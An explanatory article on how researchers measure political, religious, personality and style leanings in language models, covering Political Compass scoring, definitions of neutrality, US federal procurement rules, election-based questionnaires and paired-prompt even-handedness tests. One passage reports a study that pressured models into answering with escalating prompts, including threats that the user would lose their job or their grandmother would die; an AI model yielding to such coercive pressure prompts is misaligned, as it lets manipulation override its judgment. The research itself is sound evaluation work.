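# Measuring political, religious, personality and style leanings in language models with opposed positions

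## What does it mean to place a language model between two opposite positions?

Tests of leaning place a language model on a line between two opposite positions, such as left and right, religious and secular, introverted and extraverted, or brief and wordy. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Researchers took most of the tests from political science and psychology, which use them to measure people. Journalists and AI developers now run them too, and US federal agencies may ask vendors for the results before buying a model.

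A score depends on the model, but also on which questions the tester asked, how they turned the answers into numbers, and which point on the line they treated as neutral. Many disputes over whether a chatbot is biased are about where that neutral point should be.

### The parts of a test

The line is called the axis, and its two ends are called the poles. An item is one statement, question or pair of statements that the tester puts to the model. The Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire that many researchers have given to chatbots, has 62 items and two axes, one economic and one social. The model answers each item on an agreement scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An agreement scale has a middle answer only if it has an odd number of steps. Otherwise, every answer falls on one side.

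In a forced-choice format, the model must pick one of the given answers. *MindShift* (2025), a study of how models take on described personalities, allowed only "true" or "false" in reply to statements such as "I am the life of the party". Agreeing with that statement counts towards extraversion, so the item is forward-keyed if high scores stand for extraversion. "I prefer to keep to myself" is then reverse-keyed, because agreeing counts towards introversion. On an agreement scale from 1 to 5, the tester subtracts reverse-keyed answers from 6, then usually averages over all items. A model that answers 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second scores 4 on both, since 6 − 2 = 4, and averages 4. Mixing the two kinds of item guards against response bias, a tendency to pick a certain kind of answer, such as "agree", whatever the item says. If all items were keyed the same way, this bias could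 be mistaken for a leaning.

### What differs when the respondent is a language model

Unlike a person who fills in a questionnaire once, a language model can answer the same item a thousand times and give different answers. It generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picking one, and repeating. The text it receives is called the prompt. Developers often put a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely continuation, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often.

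Testers can give a model the same item many times and count its answers, or they can read the answer probabilities directly. Counting is common partly because, as *MindShift* notes, those probabilities are often hard to get from closed models.

A model's answers on a political test also depend partly on what its developer wanted them to be. After a model learns to predict text in pretraining, its developer trains it further, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding answers that come closer to written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

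This later training can also lead a model to refuse to answer. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. They opened a new chat for each question and told the chatbot to choose the option it thought most appropriate. If it refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times. Most chatbots answered after one or two repeats. The researchers ran each question three times and recorded the most frequent answer, or the median if all three differed. Arya, a chatbot built by the conservative social network Gab, changed its answer between runs on 42.5% of the questions, which the single recorded answer doesn't show. The researchers note that this inconsistency may mean the model has no stable political view to record.

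### Three meanings of bias

When people call a model biased, they may mean the position it states, the way it treats people on each side, or the slant readers perceive in its answers. Testers measure the stated position with questionnaires. They measure treatment with paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in which side they come from. They measure perceived slant by asking readers which side an answer favours.

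A model might agree with a carbon tax on all questionnaires that include it, yet write equally good essays for and against the tax and give an overview that readers on both sides find fair. This model's only leaning is in its stated position. A second model might refuse the questionnaire item, but write a full essay for the tax and give opponents only a few hedged bullet points. It states no position but treats the two sides unequally, and its users may never notice because each sees only the essay they asked for. A third model might state no position and write two equally good essays, but still seem slanted to opponents of the tax, perhaps because its overview opens with climate damage.

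Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded differently to two kinds of test. It mostly refused the Brookings quizzes, and when it did answer, it sometimes added that its choice was arbitrary. We can learn little about such a model from a questionnaire. In Anthropic's own paired-prompt test, the same model refused only 3% of requests and scored 94% for even-handedness, which measures whether a model answers both sides of a pair with similar quality and engagement.

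Some definitions combine these meanings. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores an answer for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, refusing without good reason, dismissing the user's view, and amplifying the user's slant. The first fault concerns stated position and the rest concern treatment. A single total over all five is convenient for tracking a product across versions, but two models could reach the same total through different faults.

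### Where is the neutral point?

A leaning is a distance from a neutral point, which is the position a test treats as showing no leaning. There are at least four reasonable ways to define that point: the middle of the scale, the average of some population, equal treatment of both sides, or the judgment of readers from both sides.

The first two are easy to confuse. For example, 62% of the public might support a tax, and a model made to choose between "support" and "oppose" might pick "support" in 62% of runs. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the model's average is 0.62. The model leans towards support by 0.12 relative to the middle of the scale, 0.5, but does not lean relative to the public's average.

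Even the match with the public is fragile. A tester who ran the item many times and kept only the most frequent answer would record plain support, a score of 1, and the model would now stand 0.38 above the public. Temperature has a similar effect. If the model gives "support" a probability of p at temperature 1, and the choice is a single step between two answers, then at temperature T the probability is

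p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

With p = 0.62, halving the temperature to 0.5 raises support from 62% of runs to about 73%, and support approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. With 100 runs, chance alone moves the observed share by up to about ten points either way, so 62 in 100 is only just distinguishable from an even split.

The population standard also requires someone to choose the population. It could be the adults of one country, the users of the product, or the world, and the averages will differ. It is unclear, too, why a majority view should count as neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) remarks that nobody in the research that gives opinion surveys to models has argued that either the zero of a political test or the spread of public opinion is "neutral", rather than just an available reference point.

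A test of equal treatment compares what the model does for each side, without asking where the model itself stands. Anthropic uses this standard and looks for similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both answers of a pair. The standard is harder to apply when the evidence strongly favors one side. In such cases an encyclopedia would normally cover views proportionally rather than equally. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which has language models rate the neutrality of articles in two online encyclopedias, follows Wikipedia in defining a neutral article as one that presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and does not exaggerate fringe views. A view that few informed people hold would get half the effort under equal treatment, but perhaps only a sentence under the proportional rule. Anthropic reduces this conflict by asking Claude for multiple perspectives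 where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, but someone still has to judge which questions lack consensus.

Stray and colleagues based their own standard of neutrality on readers' approval. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on 20 contested issues, such as abortion and gun control, then showed them chatbot answers and asked how much they approved of each. They converted the five-step agreement scale into scores from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores for each side of an issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

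Both conditions are necessary. Averaged over the issues, the default answers of xAI's Grok 4.1 got nearly equal approval from the two sides, 0.60 from the more conservative and 0.61 from the more liberal. But they reached the frontier on only 5% of issues; on the rest, other answers pleased both sides more. GPT-5.4's default answers got 0.60 and 0.72, a liberal lean by this standard. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to write one short paragraph for each side, approval was 0.68 and 0.69, and that balanced answer was the neutral one on 60% of issues.

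The method measures approval rather than accuracy, so it could in principle reward an answer that pleases two mistaken groups. Stray and colleagues hypothesize that the need to satisfy opponents will instead encourage factual answers. Their 20 issues are all disputes over values, which they chose because any definition of neutrality has to deal with differences that facts cannot settle. Some readers also object to balance itself. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because, in their view, the question did not have two sides.

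The evaluation in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) is based on the view that neutrality has no single scalar definition, so it grades answers as pass or fail instead of locating them at a point on a scale. Senior experts supplied the editorial rules, which set separate standards for different types of prompt. An answer passes if it is "approximately neutral", and only answers that fail are labeled left or right.

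### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be fully neutral, and that developers should aim for approximations. By neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their case has several premises:

- Nobody can avoid taking some position. Even the idea of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility.
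- There is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because the moderate views between left and right are a political position themselves.
- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
- Models learn from biased data and biased human ratings, and because their answers vary by chance, even a model that is neutral on average can be biased in a given instance.

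The premise about values is sound, but it proves less than the title suggests. It rules out neutrality that rests on no values, but it does not rule out impartiality between two named sides based on values both accept. Fisher and colleagues allow, among the alternative views they discuss, that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible on this basis.

The premise about moderates is a strong objection to using the middle of a scale, because a centrist on taxation holds a view that people to the left and right reject. It is a much weaker objection to equal treatment, which does not place the model on the spectrum, or to balanced approval. Stray and colleagues show that if the frontier is continuous, and some answers on it please one side more while others please the other side more, then it contains exactly one point of equal approval. Their survey suggests that models can get close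 to that point in practice, since on each of the 20 issues at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The premise about values still applies to their standard, which depends on who defines the sides and on the decision to weight them equally.

The premises about inaction and verification are hard to reconcile. If consequences are too uncertain to judge, it is difficult to know that inaction generally helps the stronger side. A tester can also examine the answers themselves, comparing two essays without knowing what the developer intended or how an election will turn out.

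Training and chance are good reasons to expect that a model will not be neutral by default, and to run each item many times. They create an engineering problem of uncertain size, but they don't show that neutrality is impossible. On the whole, the argument succeeds against the idea of one neutral point that everyone must accept, but it doesn't rule out that a model can be close to neutral by a stated standard. Fisher and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion. They quote the political philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight approximations of it.

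| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The model declines | Users lose information; refusing only one side is itself a bias |
| Single answer | Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering | Frustrates users; the chosen fact can look like an endorsement |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable; weak views gain standing |
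| Single answer | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the bias | The label does not remove the influence |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | Users and topics get the same treatment whatever their politics | Rules out personal tailoring; single answers can still take a side |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | May entrench that leaning |
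| Whole system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users meet contradictory answers |

Uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality are opposites, so a developer who moves towards one moves away from the other. Under uniform neutrality, equal treatment can coexist with a stated position. In Fisher and colleagues' example, a model should express similar sentiments when asked how it feels about Donald Trump and about Barack Obama, which it could do while taking a side in every answer.

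A test in early 2025 checked which approximations of neutrality models used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o set out several views in 99.3% of its answers, while the Chinese model R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21%. The ranking is tentative because GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time.

### The US federal neutrality requirement

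The choice of standard has had legal weight in the United States since 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agency heads to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" concerns factual accuracy and the admission of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors may meet the second principle by disclosing, for example, the system prompt or evaluations, which would count as system transparency in the terms of Fisher and colleagues. It is harder to test whether a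 developer encoded a judgment intentionally, for the reason they give.

The White House Office of Management and Budget implemented the order on 11 December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Every vendor must supply basic documents such as an acceptable use policy. Agencies may also request the vendor's own bias evaluations and the method used, and the office gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

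Agencies have since implemented it in different words. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) set mandatory department-wide rules in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording and the ban on embedding partisan judgments after complaints in public comments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers, and they have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The government keeps the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias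 and "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract templates for enforcing the principles.

Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance specifies a neutral point or a passing score. A vendor could submit good paired-prompt results for a model whose questionnaire answers put it well to one side, and both measurements could be correct.

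## How do political questionnaires place a model on a left-right axis?

Political questionnaires turn a model's answers into a position in two main ways. Some, such as the Political Compass Test, give every answer a fixed number of points and add them up. Others, such as tests built from election questionnaires, compare the model's answers with those of real parties or politicians.

### The statements and the two coordinates

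The Political Compass Test has been online since 2001. Of its 62 statements, 7 are about the respondent's country and the world, 14 about the economy, 18 about personal social values, 12 about wider society, 5 about religion and 6 about sex. Each statement is a single sentence, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" or "All authority should be questioned". Respondents answer on a four-step agreement scale with no middle option.

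The website then shows two coordinates, each between −10 and +10. The economic axis runs from left (negative) to right (positive), and the social axis runs from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive). "Libertarian" here refers only to personal freedom and authority, so someone can be both libertarian and economically left. A score of (−4, −5) is in the libertarian-left quadrant.

### How the hidden scoring works

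The website does not publish the points behind each answer. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out from the outside. They filled in the test at random 372 times, submitted each set of answers to the website and recorded the coordinates. They then searched for points that would reproduce those coordinates, using 322 of the sets, and checked the result on the other 50. The typical error was about 0.003 points on the 20-point scale, so the scoring is almost certainly a plain sum:

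coordinate = constant + points for answer 1 + points for answer 2 + … + points for answer 62.

Eighteen items count only towards the economic axis, and 43 count only towards the social axis. The remaining item, on whether a free market needs limits on monopoly-building multinationals, has no weight. The researchers confirmed this on the website, where the coordinates stayed the same whichever answer they chose. An earlier reconstruction, in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), had counted 17 economic and 45 social items.

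There are 18 economic items and 43 social ones, so each economic item counts for more. Changing one answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" shifts the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item, and the social coordinate by an average of 0.47 for a social item. Both 18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 come to about 20, the full length of an axis.

Suppose a reworded prompt makes a model at (−3.00, −4.00) switch from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on three right-wing economic statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". At the average span, its economic coordinate rises by 3 × 1.11 = 3.33, to +0.33, which is slightly right of centre. The same switch on three authoritarian statements, such as "The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes", raises its social coordinate by only 3 × 0.47 = 1.41, to −2.59. The model would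 have to switch on nine such statements to cross the middle of the social axis.

The items on an axis also differ in weight. Economic items span between 0.75 and 1.38 points, so the model in the example could end up anywhere from −0.75 to +1.14, depending on which three answers it changed. Social items span between 0.36 and 0.57 points.

This makes the economic score noisier than the social score. If a respondent answers at random, the economic score has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points and the social score 1.2, based on variances calculated by Debevc and colleagues. A single run of random answers could easily score −2 on the economic axis and look like a mild left-wing leaning.

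### What random and habitual answers score

A model that ignores the statements and answers at random averages (0, 0) over many runs, the same score as a moderate, because its answers favor each pole equally often.

A model can score near the center because its strong answers cancel out. Debevc and colleagues found this in Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight open models they tested. Its average position was near the center, yet it chose one of the two "strongly" options on 79% of economic items. Its most likely answer pointed to the libertarian-left on only 50% of items, exactly what chance would give. For the much larger Gemma 3 27B, 71% of economic answers and 70% of social answers pointed that way, which is a real pattern but far from uniform. A model further from the center may therefore just be answering more consistently, and is not necessarily more committed.

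Response bias causes a different problem. Debevc and colleagues report that a model which always picks the first option scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, so it looks clearly authoritarian even though its answers don't depend on the statements. These scores result from how the items are keyed. Agreement counts towards the right on nine economic items and towards the left on the other nine, so identical answers cancel. The social items split 31 to 12, which leaves a surplus of 19 items, worth roughly 19 × 0.47 / 2 ≈ 4.5 points.

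The sign of the score is doubtful, though. The researchers report that the first option is "strongly disagree", but the larger group of social items consists of authoritarian statements, such as "An eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth". Disagreeing with everything should therefore score about −4.4, and agreeing with everything about +4.4. Either way, a habit of choosing the same answer can move a model's score almost halfway from the center to the edge of the social axis.

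Testers can cancel part of a model's response bias by averaging its answers over four versions of each question: the original, one with the order of the options reversed, one with their letter or number labels reversed, and one with both reversed. A preference for the first position or the letter A then averages out to zero, but a preference for the word "agree" or "disagree" remains because the word goes with the same answer in every version.

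### The libertarian-left finding

Researchers began giving the test to ChatGPT within months of its release. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) collected the early results in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Hartmann and colleagues (2023) put ChatGPT at about (−7, −5), and Motoki and colleagues (2024), who shuffled the statements 100 times, put it at about (−4, −4). Feng and colleagues (2023) let GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answer in its own words, then used a classifier to sort the replies into agreement and disagreement. They got about (0, −4), which is libertarian but economically central. A model that disagreed with every statement would land close to the same point, so we can't tell from the coordinates alone whether the result reflects political leanings or a tendency to disagree.

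For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado tested 24 models, which averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. When a model gave no valid answer in ten tries, Rozado picked an answer at random. These random answers would pull the averages towards the center, so they cannot explain the lean.

Newer models also score in the libertarian-left quadrant, sometimes with much more extreme scores. All the models in *The Hidden Bias* (2025) were economically left and socially libertarian. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) put GPT-4.1 at (−8.38, −8.10), using both orders of the answer options. A score that extreme requires strong left-wing and libertarian answers to nearly every item. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left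 quadrant. The larger models tested by Debevc and colleagues were mostly in that quadrant too, when their scores were averaged over 300 combinations of prompt wording, language and format.

| Study | Model | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | ChatGPT | about −7 | about −5 |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | about 0 | about −4 |
| Motoki and colleagues | ChatGPT | about −4 | about −4 |
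| *The Political Preferences of LLMs* | Average of 24 models | −3.69 | −4.19 |
| *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* | GPT-4.1 | −8.38 | −8.10 |

The first three rows are all for versions of GPT-3.5, but their scores differ by up to seven points on the economic axis. The studies agree much more on the direction of the lean than on its size.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) placed eight models on the compass using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. It measured which arguments each model covered, which came first and which got the most elaboration. All eight models were in the libertarian-left quadrant on all three measures, though the lean was often modest. On economic issues, GPT-4o opened with a left-wing argument in 61% of its answers and Grok 4 in 52%.

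All of these scores use the middle of the scale as the neutral point. As Debevc and colleagues point out, there is no reason to assume that the average person scores (0, 0).

### What happens when nobody forces the model to choose

Röttger and colleagues wrote the best-known critique of this research. They found 12 earlier works that gave the test to language models, and ten of these used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the four answers. They object that if a model takes no side by default, we can't conclude much from the side it picks when forced.

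To see how much forcing a choice mattered, they gave the statements and options to ten models in January 2024 without telling them to choose. They set the temperature to zero and counted an answer as valid only if it picked a single option. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model gave one. Llama 2 13B gave valid answers to 45% of the statements, and Mistral 7B v0.1 had the highest rate, at only 76%.

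Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not hold an opinion, usually on the grounds that it was an AI. Sixty-three gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side, and only 6 were refusals. The test has no option for a balanced answer, which was the most common kind among the 100.

Next they added increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest warned that the user would lose their job and that their grandmother would die. Mistral 7B v0.1 now answered every time. The two GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers to at least 81% of the statements, while the two GPT-4 models gave few or none under any instruction. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt contained a threat. Which models get a score therefore depends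 partly on the forcing prompt.

### What happens when the wording changes

For the paraphrase test, Röttger and colleagues kept the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B v0.1 and GPT-3.5, and wrote ten versions of the opening question with practically the same meaning. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on each statement and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" the statement. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) when they replaced "How do you perceive" with "State your opinion on". Both shifts are about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's chart for the 2020 election.

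Such shifts are less surprising given the scoring, since Mistral's 2.4-point shift on the economic axis is equivalent to switching two or three items from one end of the scale to the other. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, agreeing with some wordings and disagreeing with others, and Mistral did so on 14.

Finally, they dropped the multiple-choice options. They asked the two models to write a blog post, speak on a podcast or answer a reporter, still telling them to take a clear stance, and had GPT-4 classify each text as agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4's labels matched human labels at least 99% of the time. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and no statement showed the reverse. Of the answers that changed, about two thirds of the economic ones moved towards the right, and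 most of the social ones moved towards the libertarian pole.

A response bias towards disagreement could produce much of this pattern without any change in political leaning. In a sample of 200 hand-labelled free-text answers, 79% disagreed with the statement. Since most social items are authoritarian statements, a general rise in disagreement makes a model look more libertarian. It also moves a left-leaning model's economic score to the right, because most of the economic statements the model previously agreed with were left-wing.

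Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in ways that resemble real use, checking every result against changes in wording, and limiting claims to the setting tested. Their paraphrase results come from only two models, both now old. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, so the results cast more doubt on exact coordinates than on the quadrant.

### Why researchers still use the test

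*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* acknowledges the criticism but keeps the test because it is a widely adopted benchmark in many languages. That makes new results easy to compare with old ones, but it doesn't show that the test measures what it is supposed to. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the better argument that forced choice gives a consistent basis for comparing many models, though it concedes that the format loses the richness of open answers. It adds that other questionnaires point in the same direction, and it limits its conclusions to positions on this test, much as Röttger and colleagues recommend.

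*Bias in the Mirror* (2024) keeps the statements but replaces the four options with a scale from −10 to 10, so that a model can give a neutral answer instead of having to choose a side. The scale does not remove the sensitivity to wording, which *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also found to be strong.

Sakhawat and colleagues found, as Barmettler reports, that differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in their scores and differences in phrasing under 2%, which supports comparisons between models. Newer models may be less sensitive to phrasing than the two that Röttger and colleagues tested with rephrased questions, or models' scores may be so far apart that phrasing rarely changes their order. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) calls the test poorly documented and unsound, and proposes a shorter one based on the World Values Survey,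 an international opinion survey. But it finds some correlation between the two tests' rankings of models and says that the earlier research is not discredited.

Test scores also shift when a model is deliberately changed. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, further training of GPT-4.1 on left-coded material deepened its libertarian-left lean, and training on right-coded material erased or reversed it, so the scores are not pure noise. The test is therefore reasonable for comparing models, or versions of one model, under identical conditions and averaged over many wordings, but it is a poor basis for assigning a model an absolute position such as −4.

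### Tests built from real elections

Voting advice applications are websites where voters respond to a few dozen policy statements and see which parties or candidates agree with them most. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat gets new statements before every major election and uses the parties' official positions (*Large Means Left*, 2025). Researchers can have a language model respond to the statements and use its answers to place it relative to actual parties.

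*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) measured how much models agreed with parties in the 2025 German federal election. On average, three models agreed 79% with the Greens and about 76% with both the center-left Social Democrats and the Left Party. All three agreed least with the right-wing AfD, at 25% to 32%.

Such percentages also depend on a scoring rule. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, the Swiss equivalent, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. "Yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. The agreement score is

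agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model − politician)² / 100²).

On a single question, a model that answers "rather yes" gets an agreement score of 93.75 with a politician who answered "yes" and 43.75 with one who answered "no". A model that answers "yes" gets 100 and 0. Mild answers therefore give a model a fair amount of agreement with politicians on both sides.

Barmettler also drew a map from the politicians' answers alone and placed the models on it. The map's neutral point is the average member of parliament, and all 66 models were to the left of it. The average model was nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party. However, the models generally had the highest agreement scores with the more left-wing Social Democrats and Greens. Both results come from the same answers, so which party is closest can depend on the method.

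The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a study by Stephanie Brandl and colleagues, who had language models take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests. Candidates fill in these questionnaires so that voters can compare candidates' views. The researchers collected the models' answers in February and March 2026, around that year's general election, without giving the models any background information. They tested several leading models, including ones from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. They took the statements from the 2022 and 2026 elections and mapped them onto an economic left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis, the two dimensions of the Political Compass Test.

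All the models scored at or left of the center, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. This is milder than GPT-4.1's −8.38, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

In a second experiment, the researchers built fictitious voters from the candidates' own answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. The favored parties come from the left, the center and the free-market right, so the skew is not simply a lean to the left. Testing only the models' own positions would probably not have revealed it.

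Tests like these have three advantages over a questionnaire from 2001. Their statements are about current disputes, whereas Debevc and colleagues note that some of the older test's issues may since have become matters of consensus or dropped out of public debate. They compare a model with parties that voters know, instead of with an uncalibrated zero. They also use new statements for each election, so the statements and discussion of how to answer them are less likely to be in a model's training data.

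These questionnaires also have drawbacks. A position among Danish parties cannot be carried over to the United States, and a model's score may change between elections only because the statements changed. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) addresses the first problem by asking models to vote on motions from real parliaments in three countries, then converting the votes into positions on the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on common scales. The models again came out center-left.

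A model can also be closest to one party by a meaningless margin. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) scored texts by six models on 97 propositions for the 2026 Swedish election, from −2 for complete disagreement to +2 for complete agreement. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats. But Claude's average distance was 1.48 from the Social Democrats and 1.79 from the Christian Democrats, the furthest party, and GPT was almost equally close to the Centre Party and the Social Democrats. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin.

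## How do researchers test whether a model treats opposite political sides alike?

To test whether a model treats both sides alike, researchers give it realistic requests, such as for an essay, and compare what supporters and opponents of a policy get. They mostly don't ask the model where it stands, partly because users rarely do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. On Election Day, the political share rose to about 10%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), and most people still wanted information. They were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and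 ballot measures, which get less publicity.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias* argued that a model may also have a leaning that shows up when it is forced to choose an answer, but that it compensates for when it helps someone. If so, a questionnaire would detect a leaning that users never encounter. To find out whether users encounter it, researchers have to test the help itself.

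### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic had checked its models by hand with paired prompts since February 2025, and in November 2025 it released an automated version that anyone can run. The test covers 150 topics in US politics, drawn from 60 broad categories such as police reform and abortion. Each topic has two opposing positions, and Anthropic uses both in nine types of task, which gives 1,350 pairs of prompts. The tasks include arguing for the position, writing a persuasive essay, listing research that supports it, and telling a funny story in its favor.

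A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rates the answers in three ways, which Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* documents:

- For even-handedness, the judge sees both answers and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". It compares evidence and persuasiveness in arguments, originality and craft in stories, and completeness, clarity and accuracy in explanations.
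- For opposing perspectives, it scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how much the answer hedges or acknowledges counterarguments.
- For refusals, it scores how far each answer avoids the task. Caveats and apologies don't count as refusal if the model does what the user wanted.

Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay for expanding public health insurance and another asks for one for cutting it back. The model writes three detailed paragraphs for expansion (answer A) and a few bullet points for the cuts (answer B). Anthropic looks at the probability that the judge assigns to each option, say 0.70 for "A is better", 0.02 for "B is better" and 0.28 for "similarly helpful". Only the probability of "similarly helpful" determines the result, and the pair fails because 0.28 is below the threshold of 0.5. A pair with 0.51 would pass and count as much as a pair with 0.99.

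For the other two ratings, Anthropic adds the judge's probabilities for the top scores, averages them over the two answers and applies the same threshold. If the essay for expansion makes its case without caveats (0.05) and the bullet points contain many (0.80), the average is 0.425, so the pair doesn't count as acknowledging opposing views, even though one answer clearly does. Only the even-handedness rating can show that the model hedged for one side and not the other.

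The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass. It doesn't show how unequal the failed pairs were, or which side got the better answer. A model that failed 6% of pairs, always by giving conservatives the worse answer, would get the same 94% as a model whose failures hurt both sides equally. The judge's choice between A and B contains this information, but the published score omits it. The score should also be reported with the refusal rate, because a model that refused both halves of every pair could be rated "similarly helpful" and pass.

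Anthropic published these scores in November 2025:

| Model | Setup | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No system prompt, lowest thinking setting | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Own system prompt, thinking on | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Own system prompt, thinking off | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Own system prompt, thinking off | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No system prompt, low reasoning setting | 89% |
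| Llama 4 Maverick | Own system prompt | 66% |

"Thinking" and "reasoning" here refer to text that a model writes for itself before it answers.

Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of cases, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 35%, Grok 4 at 34% and Llama 4 at 31%. A high figure isn't necessarily good, since someone who wants a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments in it. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

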